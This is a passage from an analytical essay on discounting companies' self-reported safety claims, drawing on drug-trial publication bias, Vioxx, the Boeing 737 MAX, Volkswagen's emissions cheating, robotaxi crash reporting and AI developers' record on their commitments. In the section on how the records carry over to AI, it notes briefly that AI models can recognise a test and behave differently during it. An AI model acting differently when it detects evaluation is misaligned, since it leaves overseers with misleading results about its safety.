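Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held trials back or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that combined several trials, so some of the results they counted as unpublished had appeared in those articles. These limitations make little difference to doctors, because the literature was misleading whoever was to blame.

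### What changed after registration

Pre-registration means entering a trial in a public register before enrolling patients, usually with its main outcome stated. This lets outsiders see that the trial exists and notice if the main outcome later changes. In 2005 an influential group of medical journals began to require pre-registration for publication, and in 2007 the United States passed a law requiring registration and reporting of results for many trials.

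Oostrom found that sponsorship added 0.22 standard deviations to a drug's apparent advantage before the 2005 pre-registration rule and about 0.07 afterwards. The effect was roughly zero among pre-registered trials, but these made up only about an eighth of the sample, and the evidence that they differ from the other trials is weaker. Attitudes to openness were also changing in those years, so the rule may not explain the whole drop.

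In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 others, seven were published as failures, six went unpublished, and two appeared only in a combined article that used a different statistical method and reported a success. The likelihood ratio of a favourable publication therefore rose from 3.2 to 7.5. That figure depends on only two misreported trials, and would fall to 5 with one more or rise to 15 with one fewer. The inflation of the average effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

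Reporting also varied widely among the four drugs. Five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone, while the two newest drugs had no missing or misreported trials. A reader who applied the average discount to all four would have discounted the results for the two newest drugs too much and those for vilazodone too little.

Registration has not solved the problem. When Turner and colleagues wrote, the US government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in potential fines for late reporting, and many journals that claimed to require registration still published trials that were registered late or not at all. Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might also have brought about much of the improvement even without new rules.

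### Benefits, harms and conclusions

Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of all kinds of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the others and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often.

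These risk ratios compare two kinds of source, so they are not likelihood ratios and should not be used in Bayes' rule. They also reflect both bias and legitimate differences between studies. In an online appendix, Oostrom shows that companies tend to test more effective drugs, which is legitimate, and that they test a given drug against weaker competitors, which makes it look better than it is.

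AI safety claims are mostly about harm, and the medical evidence on how sponsors report harms is poor. The 2017 update of Cochrane's review found a risk ratio of 1.37 for favourable findings on harms, but this came from only four papers, and the true figure could plausibly be anything from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsors may understate harms badly or not at all. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* recounts that an earlier version of the review found sponsored studies less likely to report harms. The update leaves that open, so it is not evidence that companies report harms fairly.

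Sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks of method and better on blinding, so readers who judged them by their methods sections would have missed the bias. Comparing their conclusions with their results would have been more useful, because the two agreed less often in sponsored studies. For example, *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003) reports that researchers in 370 trials recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice 16% of the time when non-profit organisations paid and 51% of the time when companies did. Even after adjustment for how well the drugs had worked, the odds of a recommendation were about five times higher with company funding.

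Even the direction of the bias in the numbers can vary. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, found larger benefits when they had no company funding. Yet the company-funded studies were, if anything, more likely to favour the drug in their conclusions (18 of 19, against 21 of 28 without company funding).

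### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a large Merck trial published in November 2000, patients on Vioxx had more than four times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The article presented the difference as a sign that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so its results alone could not rule out that explanation.

Five years later the journal's editors disclosed in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking Vioxx. At least two of its authors had known about them four and a half months before publication. Someone had also deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before submitting it. Merck answered that the three heart attacks had happened after the trial's planned cut-off date.

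Including the missing cases changes the count from 17 against 4 to 20 against 4, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5. The omission was serious, but the published figures already showed most of the excess risk, and the explanation about naproxen did more to hide it than the omission did. Merck's own trials could have tested that explanation. When pooled, those available by the end of 2000 showed about 2.3 times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on the comparison treatments, which included placebo and several other painkillers. Across all the trials, heart attacks were almost four times as common on Vioxx where an outside committee had reviewed the heart problems, and no more common where there was no sign of such a committee.

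Merck's marketing was more misleading than the article. In May 2001 the company issued a press release headed "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Vioxx" (the brand name of rofecoxib). According to the drug-safety site Worst Pills, Best Pills, the FDA called this description "simply incomprehensible". The FDA sent Merck a warning letter that autumn (Josefson, 2001, *FDA warns Merck over its promotion of rofecoxib*). *Reporting bias in medical research* describes two further Vioxx trials, in patients with Alzheimer's disease or at risk of it. Their published reports called the drug "well tolerated" and gave the numbers of deaths without testing them statistically. Merck's internal analysis in April 2001 had found significantly more deaths on Vioxx, but the company did not publish it promptly.

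Merck withdrew Vioxx (rofecoxib) in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That estimate applies the excess risk from one three-year trial to every user, so it is too high if many people took the drug only briefly.

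### The form a discount should take

In these cases, most of the measured distortion came from which results were published and which ones the articles stressed. The studies would not have caught every fraud, since a company that invented its raw data could have fooled both the FDA and the journals. But selective reporting is enough to explain most of the gap between sponsored and independent results.

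Subtracting the same percentage from every figure a company publishes would therefore be a mistake. Among the older antidepressants, the journals overstated the effect of one form of paroxetine by 0.03 standard deviations and that of mirtazapine by 0.22. An average correction would have been too large for the first drug and too small for the second, and a doctor would have needed the unpublished trials to tell which was which.

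It is better to correct for the unpublished trials. Suppose a register lists five trials of an older antidepressant, and journals published three of them, all as successes. On the 2008 figures, each published success has a 77% chance of being real, and each missing trial has a 4% chance of having succeeded. A doctor should then expect about 2.4 successes in five trials, rather than the three out of three reported in the journals.

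For claims by AI developers, this means trusting a specific test score more than the developer's summary of it, then asking which other tests the developer ran. Anthropic probably reported its virology scores for Mythos 5.1 accurately. If the system card is too favourable, the more likely reason is how Anthropic chose the tasks, model versions or runs, or how it worded the conclusion.

The drug ratios should not be applied to AI. They describe claims about the benefits of one class of drugs, made by companies that had to show a regulator all their supporting trials. No outsider has yet compared a complete list of an AI developer's safety tests with the results the developer published, so nobody knows whether the equivalent ratio for AI is higher or lower than 3.2.

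## What aircraft and car makers' own safety reports were worth

Aircraft and car makers also report on the safety of their own products, and later crashes and road tests have shown that some of these reports were worth much more than others. Boeing staff certified parts of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and the government misunderstood a system that helped to cause two crashes. But pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential scheme have given useful warnings for fifty years.

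### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design, but it lets people on the manufacturer's payroll do much of the checking on the agency's behalf. According to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for Congress, the FAA delegated certification of the 737 MAX's flight control computer to Boeing in September 2016, including software called MCAS. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command, and it relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. False readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

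Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS but made it sound minor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting. Employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee who was meant to represent the FAA agreed to the plan.

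Boeing replied in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its staff had repeatedly mentioned it by name to the FAA and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had received the information in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with each other. The panel believed that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special review.

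Boeing also changed the design in March 2016, giving MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, arguing that the software "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. According to the audit that Elias summarises, the FAA did not receive a full account of how MCAS worked until January 2019, nearly two years after approving the aircraft.

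Boeing also kept a test result to itself. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the employees representing the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The law did not require Boeing to share the result. As with the unpublished drug trials, the missing result mattered more than any error in what the company reported.

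Some Boeing employees may have been afraid to speak up. In a Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. Yet seven internal audits by Boeing's certification unit in 2018 and 2019 found no violations of FAA rules on undue pressure. The audits and the survey could both be accurate, because people can feel pressured without anyone breaking a rule. But an outsider who saw only the audits would have been falsely reassured.

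The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process had still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Boeing could therefore truthfully say that the MAX had passed the required process, but that was weak evidence that the aircraft was safe.

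A committee of experts appointed by the transport secretary defended delegation in 2020, calling it an appropriate and effective tool, though it wanted the employees who represent the FAA to be completely independent in that role. It also thought certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made the plane safer.

### Delegation since the crashes

Congress responded with a law meant to give the FAA the information it had lacked. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44704* requires makers of large airliners to give the FAA the details of any system that changes the flight path without a pilot's command. They must also report any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, regardless of what the FAA has delegated. That would probably cover the ten-second test. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A related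 provision, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §44702*, requires the FAA itself to check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates decisions on critical design features, except for routine tasks.

Delegation has survived and grown. The FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years from June 2025, and the business aviation association NBAA (2025) reported that a revised order had extended delegation to some certification of aviation personnel.

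The FAA has also run something close to an experiment on Boeing's honesty. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency alternated weeks certifying finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as safe to fly (FAA 2025). After eight months, according to FAA (2026), the agency had seen comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and it gave the job back to Boeing in July.

This is good evidence, because an inspector with a stake in the result and one without judged the same products over the same period. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing them and wanted its authority back, and the FAA's announcement gave no figures. The certificates also confirm only that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is in safe condition. MCAS was part of the approved design, so even a perfect inspector at the end of the production line could have passed an aircraft that had it.

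In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion to its customers and $500 million to the victims' families. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), Boeing admitted in that agreement that it was responsible for two employees misleading the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only employee who stood trial. The Justice Department said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, but settled again in 2025 for $1.1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the new deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. The judge granted the government's request to dismiss the case but wrote, in an order quoted by FlightGlobal, that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

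### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, exists to pass on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it adds a report to a public database. In return, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report a violation within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

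The system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a normal year. NASA's analysts can call the person who filed a report for more detail before removing their name, but they do not investigate whether the account is true. They can mostly believe the reports anyway, because few pilots would invent a story about nearly landing on the wrong runway. When several reports describe the same confusing chart or faulty part, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever can fix it.

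The reports are much less useful for counting how often a problem happens. NASA warns that the number of reports shows only the minimum number of times a problem happened. Pilots also have more reason to report a mistake that a controller has probably noticed, because they are more likely to need the immunity that reporting gives them. A fall in reports could therefore mean that pilots are making fewer mistakes or that they are reporting fewer of them.

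Immunity also does nothing to encourage people to report deliberate conduct. It would have protected a Boeing pilot who accidentally flew at the wrong height, but not a company that had decided to play down a new system.

### Volkswagen and the official test

Car makers tested their own diesel cars for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which could repeat the tests. The cars ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

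The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, exposed the problem almost by accident. It had expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to hold them up as an example to Europe. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed when tested on rollers in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

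The researchers published these results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and confessed in September 2015 only after regulators refused to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Repeating the official test would never have exposed it, because the cars passed no matter how much they polluted on the road.

Official fuel figures became misleading more slowly, and mostly by legal means. The ICCT compared new European cars' official carbon dioxide emissions, which track fuel use, with records from more than a million cars in everyday driving. Actual emissions exceeded the official figure by about 9% for cars sold in 2001 and by 42% for those sold in 2015. Over those years, makers learned which tyres, temperatures and battery settings gave the best test results.

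A correction that was right in 2001 would have been badly wrong by 2015. Europe introduced a more realistic test in 2017, but the ICCT estimates that the gap between official and real-world emissions then grew again, from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to 14% for those registered in 2022. Readings from the fuel meters that European law now requires in new cars suggest a larger gap, of about 24% for petrol cars and 18% for diesels registered in 2021. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times the official amount, largely because their owners charged them less often than the test assumed.

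### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo reported that its taxis had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It calculated that they had been in about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury, than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities.

Outsiders can check much of this. Waymo must report crashes to the federal government, which publishes the reports, and anyone can download the data behind the company's comparison. But Waymo supplies the mileage, and the human crash rate is partly an estimate. Government researchers think about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards. Without that adjustment, the 80% advantage would fall to about 71%, which is still large.

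Insurance claims support the same conclusion. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's staff helped write the study, but they could not stop injured people from making claims.

The data were much weaker evidence about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than average.

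Tesla's figures looked even better but were much harder to check. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, compared with one per 702,000 miles for the average American driver. But people use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla also counted mostly crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while the national figure includes many milder ones. Autopilot may account for some of the ninefold difference, but Tesla did not publish the data outsiders would need to work out how much.

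Tesla and Waymo both report crashes under a 2021 federal order, which covers crashes in which an automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A June 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only notable consequence was a tow. The order does not require companies to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. In 2025 the public database still omitted Tesla's descriptions of its crashes as confidential but included most of Waymo's.

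A company can also file a false report. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise's report to the federal regulator left out the dragging. The company later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The loss of trust hurt Cruise far more than the fine did. California suspended its driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

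### How far these records carry over to AI

The MAX, Volkswagen and Cruise cases show how a company's safety claims can fail. But they are famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such claims fail, or an average rate of honesty to apply to AI developers. Brundage and colleagues describe aviation's safety record as exceptional compared with other forms of transport, and most aircraft certified under delegation never became scandals.

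The drug trials, the fuel figures and Boeing's alternating weeks of inspections are more useful for estimating a rate, because in each case someone compared a whole set of claims with independent findings. The journals overstated the effect of the older antidepressants by about a third, the fuel gap more than quadrupled in 14 years, and Boeing's inspection results matched the FAA's. No single rate fits all three, so a reader has to judge which of these arrangements a particular AI claim most resembles.

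Car makers had to report results from a test that someone else had designed. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and change them from one model to the next, which makes it easier to pick flattering ones and is a reason for a larger discount. A compulsory standard test would help, but the fuel figures suggest that developers' scores on it would gradually improve more than the safety of their models. AI models can also sometimes recognise a test without being programmed to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do it. In that case even a candid developer would report a misleading result, which raises the miss rate e.

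The science of AI testing is young. Brundage and colleagues point out that food safety, by comparison, rests on more than a century of research. This is another reason to expect even honest companies to miss more dangers.

Some AI claims are easier to check than claims about cars. The West Virginia researchers needed three vehicles and portable laboratory equipment, while anyone with an account can try to break a public model's safeguards. That is a reason to discount claims about products already on sale less, but not much less unless people have checked them, since Volkswagen sold its diesels in America for about six years before anyone caught it.

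The biggest difference between aircraft and car makers' safety claims and AI developers' is how readily later harm can expose a false one. The MAX's first crash came 17 months after it entered service, and the FAA then estimated that the unmodified design would cause about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. Everyday AI failures, such as bad medical advice or a break-in to someone else's computers, can also come to light and count against a developer. But a claim that a model will not help to cause a catastrophe may go untested until one happens. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence for the claim, for the same reason that 127 million miles of driving were weak evidence about deaths. Claims about catastrophes therefore deserve a larger discount than a drug company's claims about its pills.

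Reports of AI failures, by contrast, resemble a pilot's report of a mistake. A reader should generally believe a developer that discloses an incident, but treat the number of reported incidents as a minimum, since Anthropic's first count of its hacking incidents was too low. AI developers cannot get immunity by reporting to a neutral body, as pilots can with NASA, so they probably have less reason than pilots to report everything they find.

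Penalties for false statements are also weaker in AI, or at least newer. Brundage and colleagues note that the European Union lets many manufacturers declare their own products safe. Those manufacturers must test against agreed standards, keep detailed records and accept legal responsibility, and regulators make spot checks and can order recalls. An AI developer's safety claim is usually subject to much weaker requirements and checks, which is a reason to discount it more.

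Boeing and Volkswagen both misled regulators despite the threat of severe penalties, so this difference should not be given too much weight. Penalties also work best against statements that a court can show to be false. They might make a developer more careful about reporting a test score, but they would do little to deter it from saying "the risk remains low", just as they would have done little to deter Boeing from calling MCAS an addition to Speed Trim.

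Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, which may make them somewhat more careful, because one company's scandal can damage the rest. Brundage and colleagues cite the Chinese baby formula scandal of 2008, after which consumers distrusted Chinese milk in general for at least a decade. Rivals can also test each other's public models and have a motive to publicise what they find. But governments may hesitate to punish a company they depend on, such as Boeing, one of two firms that make most of the world's large airliners.

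An industry average would also be of limited use because there are so few AI developers, and they may differ from one another as much as the makers of the newer antidepressants did. So it makes more sense to judge each developer by whether it has done what it said it would do.

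## AI developers' record on their own commitments

A developer's promises are often easier to check than its test results, because many of them have deadlines. Two studies have covered enough promises to provide a starting estimate of h, the probability that a developer reports what it found. Both measure something slightly different from honesty about tests, so a reader has to adapt the figures before using them.

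### What companies could show for their promises

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on safety. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before evidence collection ended on 31 December 2024.

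A score of zero could mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept it but published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish evidence. The ambiguity is worst for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well has good reason not to disclose how. Wang and colleagues add that this commitment was a poor fit for some signatories because they largely do not develop models.

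The method could also make companies look better than they were. It excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a newspaper's evidence of a broken promise could not lower a score. A company could earn points for things it would have done anyway. The 53%, now almost two years old, is the share of indicators on which an outsider could find adequate evidence from the company itself. The rate at which companies kept their promises could be higher or lower.

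### Promises that change

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

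Developers had published an account for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts failed to identify 64% of these changes under a strict standard, and 30% under a lenient standard that accepts any mention of the right kind of commitment. About a third of the changes passed only the lenient standard because the developer described them only in general terms, for example by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive without listing which ones. The other four pairs were all revisions by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

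An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set one danger threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". A later version referred only to acceleration from "historical rates", with no number. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI also replaced a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access with a clause that left outside evaluation to its discretion, and its twelve-item list of changes did not mention this one.

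Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share falls to just under half if the 173 entirely new commitments are counted as changes too. But a new commitment does not necessarily make up for a lost one. Meta added 57 in a single revision, and the number added does not measure how much any of them constrains the company.

Developers also reported weakening a commitment less often than strengthening one. Under the strict standard, their accounts missed 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The difference appeared in seven of the eight pairs, but an omission is only slight evidence that a particular change was a weakening, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Weakenings made up 78% of all changes to existing commitments in these pairs and 82% of the changes that the accounts missed. A reader who finds an unannounced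 change therefore has reason to suspect that it weakened a commitment, but has almost as much reason to suspect this of an announced change.

Language models did much of the coding. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and a sample of the rest. Three further runs of the same model led Zhu to re-examine 249 entries, and fresh copies of the model then recoded these without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. They agreed well with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but poorly on whether the developer had fully or only partly announced the change. The strict rate on that sample varied with the coder, from 52% and 55% for the two models to 58% for Zhu.

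Zhu considers the lack of an independent human coder the study's biggest limitation. The person who settled disputes had also written the coding rules and held the hypothesis. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, and could share the same blind spots, though the results were also unfavorable to Anthropic. The figures also depend on how finely the coder divides a framework. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%. Nobody has done the same analysis for other industries' safety rules, so 64% could be unusually bad or ordinary.

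Zhu does not infer intent from any of this. The people who summarize a revision may describe the parts they worked on and care about. But the motive matters less to someone who relied on a commitment that has been removed. The practical remedy is a redline, a copy of the new text with every change marked. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, while the developer's written summaries left out two.

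### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing the changes in several revisions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but not in version 3.0, the largest revision. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

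Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split the promise into two parts. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. The second is more demanding and sets out recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

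Part of the old promise still applies in two cases. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither case applies if some of these competitors can make the argument and others cannot.

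In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its models had approached some of the policy's thresholds, but the tests were not good enough to show whether they had crossed them. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the protections needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company, and it cited a RAND report that called the strongest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

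Anthropic also made new commitments to publish a risk report every three to six months and to have outsiders review those reports in some circumstances. It published the first report with the policy and another in August. These commitments are easier to check than a promise to pause in circumstances that may never occur. But Anthropic describes the accompanying safety roadmap as a set of public goals, "not hard commitments".

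Before the revision, one critic had argued that Anthropic was untrustworthy because its leaders kept finding reasonable-sounding grounds to loosen their commitments. If they were simply learning as they went, the critic said, some of the changes should have made the commitments stricter. One of the critic's examples was a 2023 promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause, which later versions dropped without mentioning it in the list of changes. In a related discussion, one participant pointed out that firms in some industries, such as financial auditing, treat their reputation for keeping their word as essential to staying in business, and argued that AI companies were under no such pressure. An employee of OpenAI, which faced the same accusation, replied that the leaders of all AI companies had changed their views because the field had changed, and that this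 made sense while everyone was still learning.

Zhu's count supports the critic on the direction of the changes. Version 3.0 weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Anthropic's account left out 58 of those 86 changes under the strict standard and 27 under the lenient one. For instance, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped its commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The evidence that Anthropic concealed changes is weaker. It explained the central change openly and at length, and its list of changes for the first major revision, in 2024, left out a larger share of the strengthened commitments than of the weakened ones, though only ten were strengthened.

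The OpenAI employee's reply also has some merit. A company that writes ambitious rules before it knows how hard they will be to follow will mostly relax them later, even if it is sincere. But that direction is predictable, so readers should expect some of today's ambitious promises to be relaxed too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, four versions after the February rewrite.

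The pause commitment is hard to score as kept or broken because Anthropic openly withdrew it before the circumstances that would have tested it arrived. The withdrawal should lower a reader's confidence that the company will keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage against competitors, but it should not much lower confidence that the company reports what its tests find.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

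In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute means processing capacity, mostly specialised chips.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to a fifth of the company's 2023 compute, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote on resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew later summarised a New Yorker report that put the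 team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

US senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it planned to honour the pledge (US Senate, 2024). The company replied that it had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was still keeping the commitment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated this in a post quoted by NDTV.

OpenAI can partly defend itself by pointing to its original announcement. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, and it pledged the compute to work on the problem rather than to that team. The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still provide most of the compute near the end of that period. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether the pledge meant 20% a year, 5% a year or very little until the final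 year.

OpenAI's announcement promised compute for controlling superintelligent systems, but its later statements referred to safety in general, which is much broader. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI put the compute overhead of monitoring its models at about 20% in August 2026, a figure separate from the 20% it had pledged. Such monitoring might count towards the pledge if the pledge covers safety in general, but hardly if it covers only the control of superintelligent systems.

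To determine whether OpenAI kept its promise, an outsider would need to know how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since spent on the problem. The announcement gave neither figure. On the available evidence, OpenAI broke the promise as most readers understood it, but could still keep it as literally worded. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that the company had met it. Until commitments do so, readers should give a company little credit for keeping a promise that almost any conduct would satisfy.

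OpenAI still received the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study. Kahn's report appeared well before the cut-off date, but the scoring rules excluded journalism.

### Turning a record into a number

If a reader finds ten promises by one developer that have come due and judges that the developer kept seven, the raw rate is 70%. But with only ten promises, a run of easy ones could produce that figure by luck. The usual remedy is to combine the developer's record with what is known about similar companies.

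A Beta distribution is a convenient way to do this. It describes uncertainty about a rate with two numbers, which behave like counts of successes and failures already seen. The best estimate of the rate is the first number divided by their sum. For want of anything better, the reader could start from Wang and colleagues' 53% and give it the weight of ten observations, which means 5.3 successes and 4.7 failures. Adding the developer's record gives

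(5.3 + 7) / (10 + 10) = 12.3 / 20 = 61.5%

or about 62%. The estimate is still rough, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 40% and 80%. It is also sensitive to disputed cases. If the reader decides that one of the three broken promises was really kept, as OpenAI would argue about its compute, the answer rises to about 67%.

The provisional value of h is now 62%. With the tests from the earlier example (which miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones) and a prior of 80%, a claim that a model is safe has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and raises confidence to 88%. The starting value of 53% would have raised it to 87%, so finding and judging ten promises changed the answer by about one percentage point. The wide range around 62% does not affect the result for a single claim, because the formula depends only on the average value of h.

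A much better record would matter more, but it would take a long time to build. Starting from the same 53%, a developer would need to keep 37 promises in a row before the estimate reached 90%.

### Why keeping promises is not the same as candour

The example treats the rate of kept promises as if it were the probability of candour, but the two can differ. A company that misses a deadline and says so has broken a promise but been candid. A company can also appoint a safety officer and publish every report on time while wording its test results to look better than they were. Keeping a promise mostly takes effort, money and some control over events, while reporting a bad result takes a willingness to look bad.

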